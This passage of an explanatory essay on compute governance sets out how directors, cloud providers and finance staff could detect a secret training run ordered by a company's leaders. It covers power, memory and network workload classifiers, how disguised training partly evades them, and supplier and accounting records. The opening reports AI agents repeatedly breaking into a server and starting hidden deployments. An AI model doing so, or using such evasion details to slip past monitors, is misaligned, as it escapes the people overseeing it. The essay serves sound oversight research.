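People with access to the trace looked at it and recognized it as suspicious, but decided to do nothing, perhaps because the activity came from a job they already knew about. After the crash, staff wiped the server, fixed the flaws and resumed training, and within days the agents had broken into it again. More generally, METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly start small deployments without any human's knowledge.

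Staff have also deliberately misused research computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by doing large numbers of calculations. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said he had been testing the machines, but neither university had authorized any tests. In 2018 Russian authorities arrested engineers at a nuclear weapons center in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. The BBC reported that the center's security department found out when the engineers connected the machine, which was supposed to stay offline, to the internet.

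The calculations alone might have gone unnoticed in Sarov for much longer, since a supercomputer is supposed to be busy. But the normal number of internet connections was zero, so even one was noticeable. The Mexican company also had a clear baseline of $180 a month, whereas METR's normal use varied so much that $600,000 did not stand out. Legitimate computing use across an AI company changes by thousands of chips from week to week, so a baseline for each team or type of job would be much more useful than one for the whole company.

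Checking who owns a job can expose unauthorized use. METR's staff found the theft by asking which evaluation the extra use belonged to, and the bitcoin miner's excuse failed because nobody at either university had approved his tests. But this check would not catch a covert run ordered by a chief executive, because the job's owner will confirm that it is legitimate. Someone outside the chief executive's control would have to compare the largest jobs in the scheduler log with the projects the board has approved, and ask about any that don't match.

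## Telling training apart from inference, evaluation and synthetic data generation

The finance analyst at the hypothetical company found ten million chip-hours under "testing" and saw nothing odd about the total. Testing usually means giving a finished model questions and scoring its answers, which is a form of inference. If the chips had spent six weeks training a model instead, the label was false. Someone might be able to show this without seeing the team's code or data by using workload classification, which means inferring what kind of job a chip is running from its power use, memory or network traffic.

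The evidence on how well this works is very new. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, and that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised workloads. Experiments published since June have begun to fill both gaps, although none used more than eight chips at once.

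### What the chips do differently

Inference consists of forward passes, in which a chip runs the input through the model's weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. Training also starts with a forward pass, but the software then compares the output with the desired one and runs a backward pass, which calculates how changing each weight would affect the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The rule of thumb for training is therefore six FLOP per token for each weight, with two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass.

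The backward pass produces values called gradients. In a large run, each chip handles only a share of the work, so the chips exchange gradients before a program called the optimizer changes the weights. This cycle repeats, often about once a second. The job also saves a checkpoint from time to time. Inference has no gradients or optimizer, and because the weights stay the same, there is no reason to keep saving them.

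| Step in training | Power | Memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Long stretch of high draw | Gradients and stored results from the forward pass | Some gradient traffic may already begin |
| Optimizer update | Short dip | Extra records for every weight, kept throughout the job | Usually little traffic |
| Exchange between chips | Repeated drops while chips wait | Little change | Large, regular bursts between chips |
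| Checkpoint | Sometimes a pause | Little change | Large write to storage, perhaps every half hour |

A chip's power draw alone is a poor guide to whether it is training a model, because inference includes two very different kinds of work. Reading a user's prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does. Generating the answer one token at a time leaves the chip waiting for data from memory much of the time. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, examined 286 set-ups that did no training. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

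They argue that energy is still a lasting clue, since training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running inference on the same number. But a checker can use that ratio only if she knows how many tokens the chip has processed.

Total memory use is also ambiguous, because a chip with full memory could be doing either training or inference. *TIDE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning systems, notes that training needs more memory than inference. But serving software often fills the spare memory with stored calculations for conversations in progress.

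Network traffic distinguishes training from inference better, at least between large groups of chips. Once a group has loaded a model, text inference only requires prompts to come in and answers to go out, while training requires the group to share gradients for the entire model with other groups. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that governments could use this difference by giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast internal connections and very slow external ones. The group could then serve text but not take part efficiently in a large training run. A company's own network staff could look for the gradient traffic without restricting anything.

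### Two experiments on real chips

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were jobs such as scientific computing and video rendering. A classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees then labeled 30-second stretches from runs that were not in its training data.

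The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training (its false-positive rate). Collecting the readings doesn't measurably slow the chips, so a company's data-center staff could easily collect them, and may already do so for maintenance.

In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a method that bypasses the chip's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of the current, covering 17 openly available AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted traces from models it was not trained on into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was a brief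 drop in current during the optimizer update, when the chip mostly moves data instead of calculating.

Both pairs of researchers also disguised training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari created 20 families of disguises and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It caught an average of 95.2% of the training when the disguise's designer had no access to the classifier. The average falls to 92.2% when it includes disguises by designers who had studied an earlier version. For five families, the classifier caught less than 90%.

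Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces, using four disguises. They tested their hardened detector on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the remaining one it caught between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule for spotting the optimizer update.

These disguises slow training by 28 to 69%. At half speed, the six-week covert project would need 12 weeks or 20,000 chips, and either would make it easier to find in the scheduler log. The drop from 95.2 to 92.2% is a more practical concern inside a company, because an executive could probably get a copy of any classifier the company's own staff had built. The people who run the classifier would have to keep it away from the leadership.

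### Many honest jobs and few false labels

Suppose a company labels 10,000 jobs as inference, but ten of them are really training. With 98.9% recall, the classifier would catch about ten. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the 9,990 genuine inference jobs, or about 306. Only about one in 32 flagged jobs would be training.

The flags would still save a checker a lot of work, because she would look into about 316 jobs instead of 10,000 and could start with the largest. A second test with the same error rates would leave about ten real cases and nine false alarms, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But chip readings and cable current both depend heavily on power, so tests based on them would probably be wrong about many of the same jobs. Gradient traffic or checkpoint files would make a better second test.

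The example treats each job as a single decision, but Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to 30-second stretches. An honest hour-long job contains 120 of them, so if mistakes happened at random, about 98% of such jobs would have at least one false flag. The checker could avoid nearly all of these false flags by flagging only jobs that look like training for at least half their length.

In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a kind of inference that resembles training will keep resembling it. If about 3% of the company's legitimate jobs are of that kind, the 306 false alarms will remain no matter how long the checker watches.

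Attempts to tell training apart from other workloads can fail badly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November, Kimpson (2026) ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from an H200. The version hardened against disguises classified all the ordinary prompt reading as training. The original version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one hidden training run.

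Kimpson used a much smaller AI model and sampled the current far less often, which may explain part of this. But a company's serving computers would also differ from the chip in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, and their examples of inference included no text generation. A detector that classifies prompt reading as training would be useless at a company with millions of users.

### Reinforcement learning

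Every chip in a pretraining job is training the model, but most chips in a reinforcement learning job may be doing inference, because the model has to generate many attempts before the optimizer changes the weights. The job then copies the new weights to the chips that will generate the next attempts.

In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour (2026) timed these steps for a model with 32 billion weights. Generating text took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were longer. *BatchGen* (2026), which describes software for generating text in bulk, gives a higher estimate of 60 to 80% of training time, and *NgramRL* (2026) reports that the share can exceed 70% of each step.

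Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example at close to frontier scale. Reflection, a company that publishes the weights of its models, used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, during which the model generated more than 100 million attempts. For every chip that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated text. If all the chips ran throughout, this stage took about 7 million chip-hours. Pretraining took 3.2 million, on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. So reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference than pretraining does, used most of the chip-hours in these two stages.

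The hypothetical covert project, with 10,000 chips for six weeks, is similar in size. If its leaders divided the chips as Reflection did, about 8,000 of them would only generate text, and a classifier that examined one of those chips would correctly label its work as inference. A checker who picked five of the project's chips at random would have at least a 30% chance of finding no training, so she would need to examine the job as a whole.

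Some systems mix the two kinds of work more closely. *TIDE* describes a system in which chips switch from generating text to training as soon as they run short of text to generate. In *CTRL* (2026), training and generation run on the same chip at the same time. The classifiers in the two experiments learned mostly from jobs that were clearly one or the other, so their accuracy on such mixtures is uncertain.

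The movement of weights is probably a better sign. A chip that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks, while the chips that generate samples in a reinforcement learning job need new ones every few updates. For a trillion-weight model, the network would carry two terabytes each time. Staff who monitor the network could notice these transfers even if every generating chip looked like it was serving customers.

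### Synthetic data and evaluations

Synthetic data generation is physically the same as inference. A model writes text, computer code or solved problems, and the company stores them to train another model later. Generating the data involves no backward pass for a classifier to detect.

Timing can help distinguish synthetic data generation from serving customers, because customer traffic rises and falls with the time of day, while a data-generation job can run at a constant rate all night. But so can legitimate bulk work for a customer, such as summarizing an archive. The destination of the output is a more useful clue, since answers to customers leave the company and usually appear on a bill, whereas synthetic data ends up in the company's own storage. A checker who found synthetic data would still learn little about any covert run, because the company's next approved model may need exactly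 the same data. Evidence of misuse would appear only when someone trained a model on it.

Evaluations come in bursts, whenever researchers want to compare models or check the progress of a training run. They can be large and irregular, as METR found when three weeks of stolen use blended in with its own. Bulk evaluations can also cause false alarms because the chips may repeat forward passes in step with one another. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) warns that this could produce a training-like cycle in power use.

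The pattern of evaluations might expose a training run. If a burst of tests follows each new checkpoint, someone is probably training the model being tested. The checker could then ask which model it is and check whether it is on the list of approved projects. The model might be an ordinary experiment that nobody plans to release, but asking about it would be much more specific than asking why "testing" used ten million chip-hours.

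### From eight chips to a data center

Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight chips in a single server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They did not test chips serving many users at once, which is how a large AI company uses most of its inference chips. They also tested only Nvidia chips, although Google and Amazon design their own. The 3.06% false-positive rate could therefore be quite different at a frontier company.

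Larger training jobs may be easier to recognize. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training that ran on several chips, the classifier still detected at least 99.6% of it, probably because the chips had to communicate. They expect the same to hold in larger clusters, but going from eight chips to 10,000 is a big extrapolation.

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training in power-meter readings for a whole data center. They used simulated readings because companies do not publish detailed power measurements from their data centers. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, far more than an electric utility takes.

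Loads other than training can produce the rhythm that the method detects. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including a power controller and a service that received requests at regular intervals. Their classifiers labeled each one as training in at least 97% of cases. Batteries that smooth out power swings for the grid could also hide the rhythm, unless the meter sits between the batteries and the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing could have taken place.

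All of these methods depend on measurements that nobody has falsified. The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment pass through software that the operator of the machines controls, and their results rest on the assumption that nobody can falsify those readings. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that guaranteeing this requires hardware that resists tampering by skilled and well-funded attackers. A clamp on the power cable avoids the chip's software, but someone would have to install and guard a great many clamps.

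Most of this research is about governments checking one another or checking companies. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying chips by power use would likely be difficult if a government tried to evade the check. A chief executive has fewer technical experts than a government, but has authority over the staff who collect and store the readings. An internal auditor would need the readings to go directly to a system the infrastructure team can't edit.

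### Permitted training and hidden training

A perfect classifier would have flagged every one of ByteDance's thousands of daily training jobs, though they were ordinary business. Leaders at an AI company may not need to disguise a covert run as inference, since they could call it an experiment. The classifier would show that the chips were training, but not who approved the job or what the model was for, so a loyalty fine-tune would look like any other small fine-tune.

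Classifying workloads is more useful on chips that should never train anything. If a company reserves 50,000 chips for serving customers, even a short training job on them is suspicious. Classification would therefore make it harder for leaders to borrow these chips for secret training at quiet times of day.

Kimpson's main experiment suits this situation because it tests whether a chip is doing its declared work and needs no examples of hidden training. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it read prompts, generated text or sat idle, then built a monitor that raises an alarm at anything else. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within normal service, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

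The monitor needs recordings of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. A real service runs many models under changing loads, and Kimpson did not test how many recordings it would take to cover them. Someone independent of the operator would also have to supervise the recordings, because contaminated ones can make the monitor miss training with no visible sign. Occasionally running a known training job would expose some of these failures.

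An alarm may have an innocent cause, such as a new product missing from the recordings. The staff member investigating it can ask the serving team what changed and whether anyone authorized it. The permitted work on the research chips changes every day, so there she would have to start with the approvals and compare the job logs with the chip-hours the company budgeted for each project.

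## What cloud providers and chip suppliers can see

Suppliers keep their own records of the chips an AI company uses, mostly to bill correctly and replace broken machines. A chief executive can order staff to delete the company's job logs but has no authority over the records of a supplier such as Amazon.

### Renting, leasing and owning

Most leading AI companies rent at least part of their computing capacity. They usually reserve a cluster (a group of linked computers) from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The provider owns the chips and maintains the building, while the company's engineers run their own jobs remotely. A company can also lease chips at a site that a partner operates, or own the whole data center.

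| Arrangement | Outsiders closest to the work | What they can usually measure | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved cloud cluster | Cloud provider | Chips, hours, power, network traffic, faults | Code, data, the purpose of a job |
| Leased site run by a partner | Site operator | Chips installed, power, repairs | Code, data, often individual jobs |
| Company's own site | Chip supplier, builder, utility, lender | Chips delivered, total power, loan payments | How the company uses the chips |

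*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of cloud providers' records, based on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with them. Every provider knows which hardware a customer reserved and for how long, because it charges for both. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify these billing records. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. Providers generally don't collect customers' code, training data or settings, and they design their systems so that staff can't inspect this material.

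Suppose the hypothetical company had rented its 200,000 chips from one provider instead of buying them. The provider could calculate from the contract alone that the company had about 200 million chip-hours available over the six weeks. The company's bill would be the same whether or not ten million of those chip-hours went to the covert project.

To notice the project, the provider would have to look at activity inside the reservation. Heim and colleagues point out that heavy traffic between machines suggests they are working on the same job, even if nobody can tell what the job is. So the provider could in principle work out that about 10,000 chips worked together for six weeks, and when. If the company's leaders had deleted the matching entry from their own scheduler log, an investigator with both records would see the gap. She would need to request the traffic measurements before the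 provider discarded them, and the provider has less reason to keep them than its billing records.

### Confidentiality and confidential computing

Contracts limit what a provider's staff may look at. Under the terms that Heim and colleagues reviewed, a provider doesn't open customer data without permission unless it must do so to keep the cluster running or comply with the law. Providers also audit which of their employees looked at the data, when, and whether they were authorized. An AI company could hardly put its most valuable models on someone else's computers without such terms. But in practice, the customer's permission comes from the managers who run the account.

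Confidential computing adds a technical barrier to what cloud providers can see. The customer's code runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The processor first produces a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded. The customer checks this statement and then releases the key that decrypts the code and data inside the protected area. Nvidia's H100 supports this, as do recent server processors from Intel and AMD.

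Confidential computing encrypts a machine's memory, so a provider's technician who examined it could not read the data. The provider could still count the chips and hours used, and would still have to supply the power. Confidential computing therefore does little to hide a run's existence or size from the provider, but it makes the run's purpose even harder to discover.

The same technology could also let a customer prove to a checker that it had or hadn't trained on a particular dataset, or that a particular model had achieved a certain test result, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against well-resourced governments. Inside a company, management would decide which facts to prove. The proofs would help directors only if the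 directors could choose the questions themselves.

### Several suppliers, each with a partial view

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use this in their own competitive strategies, Forlini reported. All three companies supply Anthropic with computing, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. The warning is about commercial information, such as how much capacity Anthropic needs. A supplier could learn much of this from Anthropic's orders alone.

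Anthropic has also built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer," software that spreads its work over different chips at different cloud providers. It did this to lower its costs and depend less on any one supplier. As a side effect, each supplier sees only part of what the company does.

If the hypothetical company rented 50,000 chips from each of four providers and ran the covert project at one of them, a fifth of the chips it rented there would be busy with one job for six weeks. The provider might well notice, but it couldn't tell whether the job was training the company's next flagship model, or whether the company had moved other projects to a rival cloud to make room. Only the company's own software would show what it was running across all four providers.

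An outsider can't assemble a full list of a company's suppliers from that company's public filings alone. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with documents filed by its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, names Anthropic in its filings, but the prospectus doesn't name Akamai. A company can include a contract in its totals without naming the supplier, so such an omission isn't evidence of concealment.

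A director can ask management for the full list, but a small new contract might not stand out on it. Anthropic buys extra short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the same newsletter, puts this spending at $5 billion for a single quarter. Ten million chip-hours at $2 each would cost $20 million, or 0.4% of that. If a covert team rented all its chips from a supplier that nobody else at the company used, the supplier would know almost exactly how big the project was, but it would have no reason to suspect that the board didn't know about it.

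### Proposals to make providers check

Heim and colleagues think governments should give cloud providers a formal role in overseeing AI development. As record keepers, providers would retain usage data that regulators could request, for instance after an accident. As verifiers, they would ask customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model what each large job was for. They would compare the answers with the power and network measurements, and investigate if the two didn't match or the measurements were unclear. Providers could also cut off customers who broke the rules.

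The checks would rely on workload classification, whose error rates on real clusters are still uncertain. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to the government.

A customer might try to avoid these checks by splitting a training run among several providers, so that each part looks too small to matter. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to stay below the reporting limit. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers share information to catch customers who do this.

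Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, worked out how the detection could operate:

1. Each provider records the chips, hours and network speed of every job, and asks the customer what the job is for.
2. It marks the job as possible training if the customer says so, or if the maximum computation, the computation per second or the network speed exceeds a threshold. The suggested threshold for computation is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which a US executive order then required developers to report a run.
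3. Providers or a regulator add up each customer's possible training jobs. They combine jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data.
4. If the combined computation or its rate exceeds the limit for a full training run, an inspector takes a closer look.

The main argument for this method is that a customer can disguise training by adding other activity, such as fake internet traffic that makes the job look like a public service, but can't remove the computation that training needs. The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that they know who their customers are, and that they share reports. Sharing is the least certain of these because it would require cooperation among competitors and, eventually, among governments.

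Seferis and Fist write that their method would fail if engineers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because the providers would see little traffic between the parts. Experiments had already cut the traffic about 500-fold, but with small models and only 32 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a later example, INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronized the sites only once every 38 minutes.

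Even that schedule would produce a lot of traffic for a large model. If each site sent a full two-terabyte copy of a trillion-weight model every 38 minutes for six weeks, it would send about 3.2 petabytes. Compression would reduce the amount, but providers could see the traffic because they meter data that leaves their clusters. If the customer were an AI company, interpreting the traffic would be harder than seeing it, because the company may have ordinary reasons to copy models and datasets between clouds.

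The larger problem is that this method is designed to find customers who secretly train frontier models, while the company in our example trains them openly. At their combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, its 200,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days, so the method would flag the company in the first week and keep flagging it. A cloud provider couldn't tell which of the flagged jobs were covert, because it has no list of the projects the board has approved.

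US law doesn't currently require providers to do any of this. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded one of the two executive orders the rule was based on. The rule would have added little in the case of a covert run at an American company, because it covers foreign customers and the company's identity isn't in dispute.

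### Why a provider might not ask

A cloud provider contracts with the company and sends its bills and usage reports to people who work for management. A technician at the provider who noticed a large unexplained job would naturally ask the company's infrastructure lead, who might belong to the covert team or pass the question to someone who does. The provider normally has no contact with the company's directors and doesn't know what management has told them.

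A cloud provider also has commercial reasons not to look into a customer's training runs. AI companies sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and they want suppliers who keep secrets. Heim and colleagues argue that the incentive for false reporting is unusually strong when a provider and a developer are close partners, since both profit from rapid progress. For such cases, they recommend more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep the two companies independent. These measures would apply to much of the industry, including Anthropic's arrangements with its three main cloud suppliers.

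Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Such a supplier would be very interested in an unannounced training run, but it would gain more by quietly adjusting its own plans than by writing to the customer's board. Using a customer's records this way might also breach the contract, which is another reason to keep quiet.

Legal duties that depend on what a supplier knows can also discourage it from asking questions. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that providing US chips or cloud services for Chinese companies' AI models may require a license if the supplier has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kharon. Export law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but a supplier that never had a reason to investigate is in a safer position than one that investigated and found something. No comparable duty requires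 a provider to tell a customer's directors about an unusual job.

The board's audit committee could address much of this by requiring the company's cloud contracts to include a regular report of the largest jobs, with their dates and the number of chips used, sent directly to the committee. The provider wouldn't need to see any code or judge which jobs were suspicious. Management would have to agree to the clause, and the committee would need someone who could match the jobs with approved projects.

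### The chips that went to X instead of Tesla

Suppliers' records have revealed a chief executive's decision at least once, though the case didn't involve a secret training run. In late 2023 Elon Musk ran Tesla, which needed AI chips for self-driving cars, and also controlled the social network X and the AI company xAI. An Nvidia memo from that December said that 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla would go to X instead. In exchange, Tesla would get chips that X had ordered for the following January and June.

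In April 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would increase its number of working H100s from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year. A few days later he wrote that Tesla would spend $10 billion on AI in 2024. Nvidia staff compared these statements with their own records and wrote in a late April email that both conflicted with Tesla's bookings. CNBC's *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* (2024) published the correspondence in June. It calculated that redirecting the shipments had delayed more than $500 million worth of chips for Tesla by months.

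Musk confirmed the diversion the same day. Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reports that he said Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on. That is plausible, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in February that it made no sense to allocate chips to a data center that wasn't ready. But a lawyer who represents shareholders told CNBC that executives without a stake in both companies should make such decisions.

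Nvidia's staff knew about more than the bookings by Musk's companies. According to an internal email from February, xAI was using Amazon's and Oracle's clouds, with extra capacity from X, and Musk wanted 100,000 chips available to xAI by the end of the year. A chip supplier may therefore know both what a customer has ordered and where else it gets its computing.

As far as the published reports show, Nvidia did not tell Tesla's directors what it knew. The news story came out about six months after the memo, and was possible only because the emails had circulated widely within Nvidia and a reporter got to read them. Senator Elizabeth Warren later quoted the memo in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest.

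A covert run within one company would be harder for a supplier to spot than the diversion, which changed the name of the customer on a shipment. Moving chips between projects at the same company changes nothing in the supplier's order book. Musk had also made his claims about Tesla in public, rather than only in a board meeting, so Nvidia's staff could check them against the bookings.

### Companies with their own data centers

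No outside cloud provider counts the chip-hours of a company that trains its models in its own data centers, as Google does. Heim and colleagues want the same reporting rules to apply to such companies, so that nobody can avoid the rules by calling the computing internal. Without such rules, the only outsiders involved are the firms that supply, build, power and finance the site.

Server builders learn the size of a project early, and they may advertise it. In June 2024 Michael Dell announced on X that his company was building an "AI factory" for xAI. Fortune (2024) quoted an analyst already estimating how xAI had split the order between Dell and its competitor Super Micro. After delivery, a builder knows how many chips the customer has but usually learns more about them only if they break.

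Utilities know how much electricity a site uses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center, because grid monitoring and satellite images would reveal it. This argument is convincing for a site drawing 200 megawatts, like the full frontier run described earlier. A new site for the six-week covert project would need only about 14 megawatts and would be much less conspicuous. Satellite images can't show whether the board knows what is happening inside the building.

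Lenders care a lot about whether a data center opens on time and whether the tenant can pay. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that hadn't started yet, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies own this capacity, and Anthropic's promise to pay lets them finance it. A covert run wouldn't affect the rent, so a lender would have little reason to look for one.

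Anthropic now plans what amount to its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the land and power, manage the sites and lease the computing to Anthropic, which expects to pay $125.2 billion over five years. These partners may be less interested in Anthropic's plans than Amazon and Google are, since they may not be building rival models. How closely they can monitor the chips will depend on their contracts and on who runs the network.

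Leaders who wanted a separate site for a secret project would need a lease, a power contract and a chip order, and each supplier would keep a copy. Using chips the company already had would create none of these records. Suppliers are therefore much more likely to reveal hidden computing capacity than a secret project that runs on known capacity.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a checker subtracts the chip-hours it has verified from a data center's total, then sees whether enough remain for a forbidden training run. Directors could do something similar, using suppliers' records for the total. If suppliers had delivered 210,000 chips and management's capacity report listed 200,000, the directors would know to ask about the other 10,000.

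## Budgets, invoices and the finance department

Suppliers' contracts and bills normally go to the finance department, so its staff could notice 10,000 extra chips before any director asked about them. But they usually check only that someone with authority approved each payment and that the company received what it paid for.

### How a payment goes through

Suppose the covert team at the hypothetical company rented its 10,000 chips from a small cloud provider for about $20 million instead of using the company's own.

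Spending starts with a budget, which sets how much each department may spend during the year. If the rental weren't in the budget, a finance analyst would ask which department was going to pay for it. Someone then has to approve the purchase, and companies limit how much each person can approve. A vice president might be able to sign for up to $5 million, and only the chief financial officer or chief executive for more. If a team split a $20 million rental into five $4 million orders to one provider in the same month, the analyst would ask why it hadn't placed a single order. But a chief executive can approve the full $20 million, so these limits are much better at stopping a rogue engineer than a project the chief executive supports.

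Purchasing staff would next have to add the provider to the list of approved suppliers, and they might ask why the team couldn't use one of the large clouds the company already had contracts with. They would then issue a purchase order, which commits the company to buy a stated amount at a stated price.

When the invoice arrives, a clerk compares it with the purchase order and with evidence of delivery. Warehouse staff can count the boxes in a truckload of servers, but the evidence for rented computing may be a confirmation from the engineer who used it, who in this case belongs to the covert team. If the order and the confirmation both list 10,000 chips, the clerk would approve a bill for that number but question one for 12,000.

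The clerk also assigns the expense to a cost center, a code for the team or activity that bears the cost. An analyst would question a $20 million charge to a cost center with three employees. At the end of the month, analysts compare each department's spending with its budget and ask managers to explain large differences. An extra $20 million would be hard to miss in a department that planned to spend $30 million, but it would be a difference of only 1% in one that spends $2 billion a month, slightly less than Anthropic probably spent on research computing in the third quarter of 2026.

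### Chips the company has already paid for

A team that uses committed capacity avoids all of these steps because the company pays for the chips anyway. Nobody issues a purchase order or receives an additional invoice, and spending matches the budget.

Leading AI companies have contracted for a great deal of computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists seven computing agreements worth $630 billion in total and reports that 70% of this, or about $441 billion, cannot be cancelled.

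A covert run on such chips displaces other work. Accountants don't record work that never happened, so whether the finance department notices depends on whose work it was. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent. At that rate, taking $700 million worth of chips away from customers, enough for the full frontier run described earlier, would put almost $5 billion of revenue at risk, and finance staff would notice very quickly. If the chips came from research, some experiments would finish late, but sales figures wouldn't change.

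Some companies charge their own teams for the chips they use. These charges partly make up for the lack of an invoice, since a large bill would suddenly appear in a covert team's cost center. But the charges are usually based on the scheduler's records, so anyone who can put a false project name on a job can also send the charge to another team.

A covert run may lead to an invoice later. If it leaves the company short of chips for customers, purchasing staff will order more and honestly record the order as capacity for customers. To connect that order with the run, an analyst would have to ask why the existing chips weren't enough.

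A cancellable computing contract gives the finance department a good occasion to ask what the chips are being used for, since anyone deciding whether to keep the contract would want to know. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

### Chips the company still has to buy

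New capacity is much easier to see in the accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than comparable computing under its long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the company's computing expense rose 77% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%, so computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs, fell from 19% to 15%. The company had to explain the drop to investors and named the short-term computing as the main reason.

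Another $700 million of computing would have raised the 58 cents to about 62, and finance staff would have wanted a reason for that too. A covert team could have avoided the question by taking its chips from the $5 billion purchase. It would have needed only 14% of the purchase, so the official explanation, high demand, would still have been mostly true.

### Serving customers or doing research

Accountants divide a company's computing expense according to what the chips did. Computing that serves customers is part of the cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of what the company sells. Computing for experiments and training new models is a research and development expense. The division determines the gross margin:

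gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

For Anthropic's first half, this gives a margin of (16.3 − 2.4) ÷ 16.3, or about 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights this figure. If the company had counted all $8.9 billion of its computing as a cost of serving customers, the margin would have been 45%. The operating loss, which EconoTimes puts at $693 million, would have been the same either way.

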